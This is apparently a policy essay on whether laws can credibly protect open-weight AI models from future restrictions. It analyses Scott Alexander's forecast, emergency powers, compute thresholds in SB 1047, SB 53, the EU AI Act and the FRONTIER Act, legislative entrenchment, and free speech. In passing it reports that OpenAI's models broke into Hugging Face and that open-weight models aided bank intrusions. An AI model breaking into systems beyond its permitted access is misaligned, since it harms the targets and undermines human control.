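Kimi K3 alarmed officials, but it hadn't caused a disaster. In August 2026, Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that the first serious harm from open weights will bring a ban, so safety advocates don't need to ask for one.

Alexander believes that the public hates preparing for disasters but is eager to react after one, often excessively. People who ask for a small sacrifice beforehand look like tyrants, while those who ask for restraint afterwards look weak. He concludes that advocates should use their limited influence on prevention only where the first disaster would leave no chance to learn from it. A takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

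He doesn't think crime with open-weight models does. If criminals use them for hacking, they will do billions of dollars in damage, and then "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He expects the same with biological weapons, because most such attacks fail and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attack that killed two people instead of one would make the government act.

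Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt one during the short period when AI helps attackers only a little. The first warning could then be a catastrophe. He replies that better tools will probably also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking will get the public's attention in any case. The reply about hacking seems stronger, because hackers attack every day.

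He calls himself neutral on open weights and isn't hoping for the ban. He values the independence that open weights give their users, and thinks supporters of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong. As far as he knows, most safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral too.

His forecast should still worry developers more than the conditional promise reassures them. An advocate can keep the promise, never asking for restrictions on a harmless model, and still expect the government to ban open weights within a few years. A company deciding whether to build on open weights needs to know what the government will do, and the promise covers only what the advocate will ask for.

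The forecast also suggests that advocates won't be much help in a crisis. A promise to leave harmless models alone matters most just after an attack, when officials want to restrict everything, but by Alexander's own account, people who urge restraint at that point get nowhere. To protect smaller models from the panic, an advocate would have to prepare a narrow law in advance, which comes close to the early political effort that Alexander advises against.

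Alexander's theory fits the events of 2026 only in part. In June, officials cut off a model because of a demonstration, before anyone had reported an attack. The Hugging Face break-in did real damage, but it didn't lead to a ban on the closed models responsible or on open ones. Neither incident was the kind of disaster Alexander has in mind, but his forecast is hard to test without a clearer idea of how much harm would be enough.

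### Do emergency restrictions go away again?

The damage to a developer depends on how long a restriction lasts. An order like the one in June would cover about 1% of a product's five-year life, while a permanent ban that began halfway through would cover half.

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that emergency powers tend to stay. He studied the growth of the American government through the two world wars and the Depression. After each crisis, the government gave up some of its new powers but remained larger than it would have been without the crisis, a pattern Higgs called a ratchet. He cared more about how much officials could decide than how much they spent, and he thought that people who had lived under a new power came to find it normal. Old emergency laws also stayed available. Franklin Roosevelt relied on the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act when he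 closed the country's banks in March 1933.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule criticised ratchet claims in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about civil liberties in emergencies. They thought that believers in the ratchet rarely explained well what would stop a later government from giving up a power it no longer needed. If every emergency left Americans permanently less free, they should have very little freedom by now, yet in many respects they have more than their ancestors did. Posner and Vermeule also point out that a power may survive because it proved useful.

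The June restriction ended in less than three weeks, and Anthropic's customers got the same models back with one extra filter. Both the company and the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could have reduced confidence in the whole American AI industry. Posner and Vermeule would expect this, since people who lose money from an emergency measure have a reason to fight it.

But officials kept more power than they had used before. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back, Anthropic accepted new duties, and OpenAI held back a model when the government asked. The industry now knows that the Commerce Department can remove a model from the market in an evening. Higgs distinguishes between how much a government does and how much it may decide, and here only the first returned to its old level.

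Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. Before officials used an export law to block its own models, it had asked for the government to have legal power to block unsafe ones. A court could still rule that the department exceeded its authority. Posner and Vermeule's last point also applies, because early government testing of models that can break into banks may be a good idea.

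The July episode is weaker evidence for either side. The government didn't adopt the restrictions that officials had threatened, so it gained no new power to keep or give up. The episode shows that organised companies can stop a restriction before it starts, which Alexander's forecast barely allows for. The purchasing rules look more like a ratchet, since Congress began with one Chinese developer on Pentagon systems and is now considering rules that cover many more developers and customers. But most of those rules are still proposals, and half a year is a short time to judge a theory about decades.

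### The attacks since September

Pressure for restrictions has grown since the summer. In South Korea, an attacker broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. In the November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party call this "an early warning".

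The two committees also discuss a new open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company. An American developer reported in September that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind American ones in cybersecurity. But their example suggests a gap of about five months, within the four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute had measured in July.

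A capability threshold set in April at Mythos Preview's level would have covered a freely available model by September. An advocate could support restricting that model, and any equally capable successor, without breaking the conditional promise.

After a serious attack on American banks, officials might also try to restrict models that such a threshold doesn't cover. The Commerce Department could write the same evening to any American company about to publish weights, even if its model had nothing to do with the attack. But the department couldn't take Zhipu's model away from people who had already downloaded it.

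## Can a statute stop an agency from lowering the threshold?

A legislature can easily stop an agency from lowering a threshold. It can write the threshold into law and let nobody else change it, or it can let an agency raise the threshold but not lower it, which is the approach of a bill now before Congress. It is much harder to stop officials from burdening developers in ways that leave the threshold unchanged. The bill would even protect the largest models from sudden federal action better than it protects the smaller ones, which the conditional promise is supposed to leave alone.

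### California's two tests

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered only models above both a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost threshold of $100 million. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, California's Government Operations Agency could have updated the compute threshold after 2027 but not the cost threshold.

The dollar amount would have left the agency little reason to lower the compute number. Suppose $100 million buys 10^26 operations (an invented price). If the agency cut the compute number to 10^25, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would still be exempt because it would cost only $20 million. But raising the number to 10^27 would exempt every model between the old number and the new one. If the price of computing halved instead, $100 million would buy twice as many operations, and somewhat larger models would become exempt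 without any decision by the agency. Cheaper computing would therefore have loosened this threshold over time, unlike the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold, which inflation made stricter.

The bill at first gave less protection to developers who modify other people's models. *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, shows that a fine-tuned copy of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new Frontier Model Division would have set this threshold, and no dollar amount limited its choice. In principle, it could have set the threshold low enough to cover a start-up that spent $50,000 adapting a model. Andrew Ng's complaint about the agency's power over the threshold fits the June version well.

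In August the bill's author, Scott Wiener, added a second dollar threshold. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties under the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin called the new threshold "permanent" and wrote that no government agency could change it.

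That was true of agencies but not of the legislature. The Assembly committee had been more careful, saying that nobody could alter the $100 million line "except by future legislative action". Still, a promise is harder to break if only a legislature can break it. An agency has to finish a rulemaking that few people may follow, while a legislature needs a majority in both chambers and usually the governor's signature.

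The August amendments also expanded the board that would approve the agency's rules, from five members in the June version to nine, with one member from the open-source community in both. Open-source developers lost voting strength but gained a number that the board couldn't change. That was probably a good exchange, since a single member could not have blocked a rule under either version.

Because the dollar amounts were fixed, the agency could not have covered a dangerous model that someone had learned to train for $20 million, and Newsom vetoed the bill partly over this worry about small models. For models above the threshold, the bill barred developers from releasing any that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and judges would have decided what was unreasonable. An open-weight developer would have had to test whether other people could modify the model to make it more dangerous.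 Courts could have made that duty stricter over the years without anyone changing a threshold.

### The laws in force

California's SB 53, a milder law passed in 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. No agency can change either number. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. SB 53 also leaves large developers to write their own safety frameworks, and no official sets minimum standards for those frameworks. Of the laws compared here, it gives officials the least room to tighten the rules on their own.

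The European Commission has much more freedom under the AI Act. Article 51 lets it raise or lower the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. They can extend that period by three more months. The Commission must update the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it out of date, and better algorithms could be a reason to lower it.

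The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk without changing the number, because 10^25 only creates a presumption. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it, so an open-weight model's popularity could contribute to its designation. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but not until six months after the designation. If a model is above the threshold, its developer can argue that it is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

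The European approach therefore tracks danger more closely than a fixed number does, but it gives developers less certainty. When a model is designated, its developer loses the Act's exemptions for open models and has to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, but the model isn't banned. The duty to reduce risks could be the hardest for open-weight developers to meet, since users can remove safeguards.

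The Commission can also change who is exempt by explaining what "open" means. Its July 2025 guidelines exclude models whose developers charge for access and models whose licences allow only research or restrict very large users. A developer with such a licence could lose the exemption even if its model had not become larger or more dangerous.

### A threshold that only goes up

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could "increase" the bill's compute threshold by regulation but would have no power to lower it. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The same limit on the Under Secretary's power applies to the revenue and spending thresholds that trigger heavier duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July with four cosponsors, two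 from each party.

Moe's argument about groups that expect to lose power implies the opposite clause, one that would let officials lower the threshold but not raise it, and at least one supporter of the bill asked for that change. The sponsors may have included the clause to reassure Republicans and industry. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that President Trump still opposed regulation.

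The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, and to consider advances in algorithms. If those advances let developers build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, following her instructions would mean lowering the threshold. But she would have no power to do so and would have to ask Congress, because the drafters chose predictability over accuracy where the two conflict.

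The clause is less clear about what happens after an increase. Suppose one Under Secretary raises the threshold to 10^27 and her successor wants to lower it to 2 × 10^26. A developer with a model at 5 × 10^26 would say the bill doesn't allow this decrease. The successor could answer that the bill lets her increase the number "specified" in the statute, which is 10^26, and that 2 × 10^26 is still higher. If she is right, developers can rely on 10^26 but not on any higher number an official later sets. If the developer is right, only Congress can correct a mistaken increase, so a cautious official may hesitate to raise the number at all.

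The bill also does not guarantee that the threshold will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary must review it at least every two years and publish her reasons, and an increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after she issues the final rule. If the compute used for leading models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow sixteenfold in two years and double again during those 180 days. The 10^26 threshold could then be 32 times stricter relative to those models when a first increase takes effect than it was when the bill passed.

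A university that crossed the line in the meantime would have fairly light duties. It would have to publish a report about each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The requirements for safety frameworks and audits apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who could change the compute number | Direction |
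|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | A state agency, with a board's approval | Either, but the $100 million test stays |
| SB 53 | In force | The California legislature | Either |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Either |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Up |

The FRONTIER Act had made little progress by December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that by early September the bill had only been referred to two House committees, on the day it was introduced. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing AI models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The IAPP, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*,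 considered it unlikely that any AI safety bill would pass before the November election. By late November, Congress still had no consensus bill and committees were arguing over who should lead, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan had by then released a revised outline, so the details here, which come from the July text, may change.

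### Stricter rules at the same number

Even if the bill passes as introduced and the threshold stays at 10^26 forever, the Under Secretary could make the law much stricter for models above it.

Developers that meet the $50 million and $1 billion tests would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework would have to cover how the developer tests for catastrophic risk and how it uses the results to decide whether to deploy a model. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, then review them at least once a year and update them as she thought "necessary or appropriate". Violations could cost $1 million a day.

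In the first year the Under Secretary might require developers to test their models with the safeguards in place. In the second she might require them to remove the safeguards first, which would make sense for open weights. In the third she might require every framework to rule out publishing the weights of any model that gives measurable help with a cyberattack. The first two steps look lawful. The third would be open to challenge, because the bill calls for developers to explain how they decide whether to deploy, not for the Under Secretary to decide for them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow". But a developer planning a large open release would have to spend money before knowing how a court would rule on the third requirement.

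The 180-day delay does not help here because it applies only to changes in the thresholds. For other rules, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a comment period and then at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. A final rule that exempts developers could therefore take six months to come into force, while one that adds to their duties could do so in a month. A drafter who wanted to protect investments would have given the longer delay to rules that add duties.

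Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer would have to publish a new report before or when it deploys a model with a "substantial modification". Examples include "releasing a model weight", if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The Under Secretary would write the criteria for deciding when a new assessment is necessary. She could treat every release of weights as substantial, or only releases of models that had done badly in earlier tests.

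A developer could publish this report on the same day as the weights and wouldn't need anyone's permission. The few companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed outside verifier, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a substantial modification. Even then, the bill doesn't require the company to withhold the weights while it waits for the result.

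The verifier has to judge whether a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because this test leaves out benefits that have already arrived, it is close to the comparison that led the regulator to break her promise in the earlier numerical example. The problem is smaller for a new model, since most of its benefits are still to come, than for one that verifiers assess every six months over several years.

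Verifiers also have a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it passed a model that turned out to be too risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Verifiers face no similar penalty for raising alarms about a harmless model. But developers choose and pay their verifiers, and few will hire one known for unnecessary alarms. The bill requires GAO to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry, which suggests the sponsors worry more about leniency.

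### Forty-five days without a judge

Section 8 of the bill would also let the Commerce secretary order a stop to the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Deployment includes making a model available for others to copy, so an order could stop a developer from publishing weights. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an attack with a biological or cyber weapon.

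The secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without warning the developer if the danger is too imminent. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The secretary bears the burden of proof but may choose the hearing officer. No court can review the order during this period unless the developer argues that the law is unconstitutional.

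The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Under the bill, the secretary could have kept the same models off the market for more than twice as long before an ordinary legal challenge reached a judge. The bill would improve on the June directive in other ways by requiring the secretary to describe the danger, state what would end the order and send a copy to Congress within three days.

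A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times but must base each renewal on a new finding about current facts. A developer could thus lose 135 days before the first renewal, which is a long time for an open-weight model that rivals will overtake within a year.

New findings might get harder to justify if another developer published an equally capable model in the meantime. The bill counts help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and an open-weight model that anyone can download seems publicly available. But a separate clause excludes information available elsewhere only if the source is "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. The secretary could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply when the other source is a Chinese model. Anthropic relied on this kind of comparison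 with other models when it tested them after the June directive.

Emergency orders can also cover models below the threshold. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order covers versions made by fine-tuning, shrinking or merging the original. It also covers later models of any size trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. The order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A start-up that had already downloaded the weights and worked alone could probably continue, but a company that helped the developer produce a small version for laptops probably couldn't.

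### Which models the exclusivity clause protects

Under Section 8's exclusivity clause, no federal official, including the president, could use any other law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly referred to Section 8. A developer could sue over a restriction that broke this rule. Export law was used against Fable 5 in June, but under this clause a Commerce secretary who feared a catastrophe could no longer use it against a model like that.

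But the clause covers only frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the department sent an export-control letter about a model trained with 10^24 operations, the developer couldn't invoke the clause. Section 8 wouldn't let the secretary suspend that model either, so an official worried about it would have to use another law, which the bill wouldn't prevent.

| Federal action | Model above 10^26 operations | Model below 10^26 operations |
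|---|---|---|
| Emergency order under section 8 | Allowed | Allowed only if the model derives from one already under an order |
| Restriction under another law, because of an imminent catastrophe | Barred | Not barred |
| Restriction under another law, because of espionage, theft or trade | Not barred | Not barred |

The sponsors probably didn't intend this. They were dealing with the models that had caused trouble, and officials are less likely to act in an emergency against a small model. A court might think it strange that Congress had limited federal power over the most dangerous models and left it untouched for the others. But a judge can't easily extend a clause that names one group of models to cover another. An advocate who wanted to write the conditional promise into the bill could propose adding a sentence that bars federal officials from restricting a model below the threshold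 because of its capabilities unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

The clause also applies only if officials act "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophe. The complaints about copying and banned chips that officials made against Moonshot in July didn't depend on an imminent catastrophe, so the FRONTIER Act would not have blocked sanctions.

An official can act for several reasons and state only one. Since the June letter to Anthropic cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses, the company would have had to persuade a court that the real reason was fear of a catastrophe. Judges sometimes look behind an official explanation, as in the census case, where the Supreme Court rejected the stated reason for a citizenship question partly because it seemed contrived. But the challengers in that case had thousands of pages of internal documents, and a developer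 might not get similar documents if the government said they were classified. The clause may also encourage officials with weak evidence of a catastrophe to cite espionage instead, because that would let them avoid the findings and deadlines of section 8.

States are a separate source of restrictions, and here the bill treats small models better. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The bar applies to models of any size, so California could not pass a version of SB 53 that started at 10^24 operations. Rep. Lori Trahan's staff name SB 53 among the laws the clause targets, along with laws in New York and Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the sponsors' earlier draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The new clause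 covers less but has no end date. A state that banned the release of certain weights outright might still be able to argue that the clause does not cover its ban, because a ban does not require disclosure, audits or incident reports.

### Courts and presidents

Developers who thought an agency had exceeded its powers would turn to the courts, which have become less willing to accept an agency's reading of a law. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now have to decide for themselves what the law means.

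This decision makes the word "increase" a more reliable limit on the agency. If an Under Secretary claimed that the word let her lower the threshold from 10^27 back to 2 × 10^26, a judge could consider her reasoning but wouldn't have to defer to it. The decision would help developers less with the yearly framework requirements, because the Court recognised that Congress can deliberately leave choices to an agency and gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that does so. The FRONTIER Act uses that word for the framework requirements. A judge would check whether the Under Secretary had stayed within her powers and explained her decision, but wouldn't replace her judgement about which tests developers should run.

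A rule that in effect banned open weights could also be challenged under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political importance. A power to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks is probably not clear enough. Smaller steps would be harder to challenge on this ground, even if a series of them had much the same effect.

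Congress could also once protect a policy from a future president by giving it to an agency whose leaders the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had allowed this since 1935 for commissions like the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2025, President Trump dismissed FTC member Rebecca Slaughter without such a reason. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court sided with him and ended these protections.

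Congress can therefore no longer make the head of an AI agency hard to dismiss, which is the protection against later majorities that Horn and Shepsle discussed. The FRONTIER Act doesn't try to do this, and in its July text the Commerce secretary appoints the Under Secretary for no fixed term. The secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making the finding for an emergency order but can go ahead if she disagrees. A president who wanted stricter framework requirements could also replace an Under Secretary who refused to write them.

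Central banks are the usual model for an agency that keeps unpopular promises. In a May 2025 order, the Supreme Court distinguished the Federal Reserve from other agencies because of its unusual structure and history. An AI regulator would not share that structure or history, so Congress probably couldn't give it the same independence. Congress could still set the threshold at 10^26 by statute, and the president could not lower it even by dismissing every official in the Commerce Department.

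## Can one legislature bind the next?

If Congress writes an openness threshold into law, a later Congress can lower it by passing another law. Calling the threshold permanent wouldn't prevent this, because in Britain and the United States an ordinary statute can repeal any earlier one. Legislators who want to bind their successors need something that ranks above a statute, such as the Constitution, or something that makes a change costly, such as a contract.

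### What "permanently" means in a statute

In his *Commentaries* in 1765, the English jurist William Blackstone stated the rule that acts of Parliament reducing the power of later Parliaments "bind not". He reasoned that Parliament is sovereign and has no superior, but a Parliament that could bind a later one would be its superior. One of his examples was a 1495 statute under Henry VII that promised nobody would be punished for treason for serving the king then on the throne. Blackstone thought it protected people from ordinary prosecutions but couldn't stop a later Parliament from condemning them by a new act.

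American courts adopted the rule that one legislature can't bind the next. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) discusses one such case, *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879). In 1846 Ohio's legislature "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County, on condition that its citizens gave land and $5,000 for public buildings. The citizens met the condition, but in 1874 the legislature provided for moving the seat to Youngstown, and they sued. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that one legislature couldn't commit later ones to a county seat. A company that spends money on open-weight models because a statute calls the threshold permanent would be in much the same position.

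The other case concerned Rock Creek Park in Washington, which Congress had "perpetually dedicated" as a park. Neighbours who had helped pay for the park tried to stop the city from building a fire station in it. The Court let the city go ahead in 1932, reading the statute narrowly to avoid deciding whether Congress could bind its successors.

When two statutes conflict, judges first try to interpret them so that both can stand. If that fails, they apply the later one. Suppose a 2027 law forbids officials from restricting any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and adds that Congress may never repeal this clause. A 2031 law then requires a licence to release models trained with more than 10^24 operations. A judge would enforce the 2031 law, even if it had passed each chamber by a single vote. The older clause would help a developer only if the newer law were vague enough for a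 judge to read it as leaving the old threshold in place.

### Should Congress be able to bind its successors?

Posner and Vermeule want to abolish the rule against entrenchment. They argue that legislatures already shape what their successors can do when they create agencies, borrow money or station troops abroad, and that entrenchment is sometimes the better tool. A Congress that wants to show an adversary its resolve could station troops where a later government would find it embarrassing to withdraw them. It could instead pass a military budget that only a two-thirds majority could cut, which the later government might prefer. Entrenchment also makes promises to outsiders more believable. A lender might accept a lower interest rate if the government needed a two-thirds vote to refuse repayment. A hospital might likewise spend more on adapting an open-weight model if lowering the threshold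 required a two-thirds vote.

One objection is that a later majority could repeal the two-thirds requirement first and then lower the threshold. Posner and Vermeule answer that the requirement can also cover its own repeal. Another objection is that legislators could evade an entrenched law without repealing it. In Posner and Vermeule's example, an entrenched law bans bicycles in a park, and a later legislature could fine police officers who ticket cyclists or rename the park a "recreational area". A later Congress could similarly leave the 10^26 threshold in place but make cloud companies liable for anything people do with the open-weight models they host. Posner and Vermeule reply that courts already deal with this kind of evasion when they apply tax laws and constitutions.

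But they argue only that a later Congress would be acting illegally if it ignored an entrenched law, and they take no position on whether courts should enforce the law against it. If courts did not, a developer would have little protection against a Congress that had voted to ignore the law.

*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) is a direct reply. The main argument for keeping the rule that one legislature can't bind the next is that the Constitution already provides a way to put a policy beyond the reach of ordinary majorities. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both chambers and then three-quarters of the states. If a bare majority could entrench a statute, it would get much of the effect of an amendment without having to persuade nearly as many people. If voters later elected a different majority, it couldn't carry out the policy they had chosen.

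Open-weight developers also have reason to be wary of entrenchment, because a frightened Congress could use the same power after an attack to entrench a threshold of 10^23. But even Posner and Vermeule say that the Supreme Court treats the rule against binding successors as an axiom, so for now a clause requiring a two-thirds vote to lower the threshold would have no legal force against a later Congress.

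### Lending to a Parliament that couldn't bind itself

A law can also last because its opponents never gather enough votes to repeal it. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call this functional entrenchment, as opposed to formal entrenchment, which a legal rule creates. The best-known example is English government debt after 1688. It is relevant here because the borrower was Parliament, which, in Blackstone's view, couldn't bind its successors.

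English kings had been unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. A year later he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They then received no interest for several years and didn't get their money back until 1628. North and Weingast point out in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that a king who may lose his throne in a war cares little whether anyone will lend to him in ten years.

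In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and took control of taxation. The king could no longer change the terms of a loan alone or dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on particular loans. From 1694 the government also borrowed through the new Bank of England, which would have had to stop payments if the government stopped paying interest. Defaulting on an old loan would therefore have made it hard for the government to draw on a new one. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697.

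North and Weingast argue that the promise to repay was believable because people who would suffer from a default could block it, not because members of Parliament were nobler than the king. In their account, Parliament didn't simply replace the king as an unreliable borrower, because a new measure needed the cooperation of the Crown, Parliament and the courts, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lose.

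Economists and historians have challenged this account. England was at war with France from 1689 to 1697, so the debt grew partly because the government needed more money. The interest that lenders demanded is a better measure of their trust. Sussman and Yafeh, in their own *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688, and that interest rates moved with wars and political instability. Stasavage found that the government's credibility depended on which party controlled the two houses of Parliament. If he is right, the power to block a default reassured lenders only while people who wanted the debt repaid held that power, so eighteenth-century lenders also faced a form of coalitional drift.

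In the United States, lowering a threshold in a statute normally requires the House, the Senate and the president to agree. Committee chairs can also hold up a bill, and under long-standing Senate rules most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Suppose that in each four-year term the House, the Senate and the president each have an even chance of favouring a lower threshold, independently of one another. A bill would have a one-in-eight chance of passing each term, and the threshold would have about a 51% chance of surviving five terms. If one agency with the same even chance could decide alone, the threshold's chance of surviving five terms would be about 3%.

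In practice these chances aren't independent. One party may win control of all three, or an attack may frighten everyone at once, so the need for agreement protects developers least when the pressure for restrictions is greatest. The need for agreement also protects existing restrictions. If a president limits open-weight releases under an old export law, opponents need a majority in both chambers to pass a bill stopping him, and two-thirds of each if he vetoes it.

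### Telephone licences

Telephone companies have a similar problem with governments. A telephone network costs a lot to build and has few other uses, so once a company has built one, the government can force prices down and the company will probably keep running it. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. It found that many kinds of regulation could work if something restrained officials from making arbitrary decisions, but that companies wouldn't invest for the long term without that restraint. It also found that some countries could restrain officials only through rigid rules, which left regulators little room to respond to new technology.

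One way to bind future governments was to write the rules into a company's licence and have courts treat the licence as a contract. In principle, the government then couldn't change the terms alone, even by passing a law. Spiller describes how Jamaica did this for its telephone company in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*. The licence assured the company such a high return, and gave it a monopoly for so long, that Spiller thought a future government might be tempted to renegotiate. A promise not to regulate any model below 10^26 operations for 25 years could also tempt a future government to renegotiate.

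Chile introduced its new electricity rules while the state still owned the companies, so investors could see how regulators applied them before buying. Many members of the public also came to own shares. Argentina privatised its telephone service with few limits on officials' discretion, and only three outside investors were interested.

Investment in Britain's telephone industry jumped after privatisation, even though the country had no constitutional protection against regulators changing their minds. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, attribute this to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts. They found that the regulatory commitment survived changes of regulators and government officials, as long as changes in government weren't long-term. Regulators gradually tightened the cap on prices, mostly because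 competition had grown and the company's costs and demand had become more favourable. Investors can evidently tolerate a stricter limit if they can see what justifies it.

A government could offer open-weight developers something similar. If a developer submitted a model for testing, the government might grant it a licence promising that for five years it would impose no new duties on that model, or on later versions that were no more capable, without an independent arbitrator's approval. The licence would protect its holder, whereas critics of AI regulation usually think of a licence as permission that officials can refuse. But it would not protect a university that never applied for one. Spiller also thinks most industries don't need such safeguards, because their equipment has other uses, as an AI company's chips do.

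### Are model weights speech?

Congress does have to obey the Constitution, and the First Amendment forbids it to abridge freedom of speech. If publishing weights counts as speech, a later Congress would need strong reasons to restrict it, whether or not an earlier statute protected it.

Courts faced a similar question about encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the State Department refused permission under export rules. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It didn't decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, is speech. The court later withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein* to rehear the case, so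 the opinion has no legal force, although other judges have cited it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but held that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

Weights are harder to defend as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people don't use them to express ideas to one another. Even an expert can't read billions of numbers and see what they mean, and their main use is to tell a machine what to do. He quotes another law professor, Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but that if this made the padlock speech, everything would be speech.

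Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. That conclusion suits their view that the government should control dangerous releases. Rozenshtein's view is more persuasive because he generally supports open models. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, writers who disagreed about the merits of SB 1047 agreed that the free speech objection to it was weak.

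A better argument rests on what people do with the weights. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a model's outputs, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. A ban on a video game would be unconstitutional for the same reason, even if the game's object code isn't speech. In 2024 he thought most users didn't need weights, since they used closed models or reached models through the cloud. That answer is weaker now that open-weight models are "surging in popularity" (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). A hospital that can't send its records to an outside server may have no way to use a capable model without the weights.

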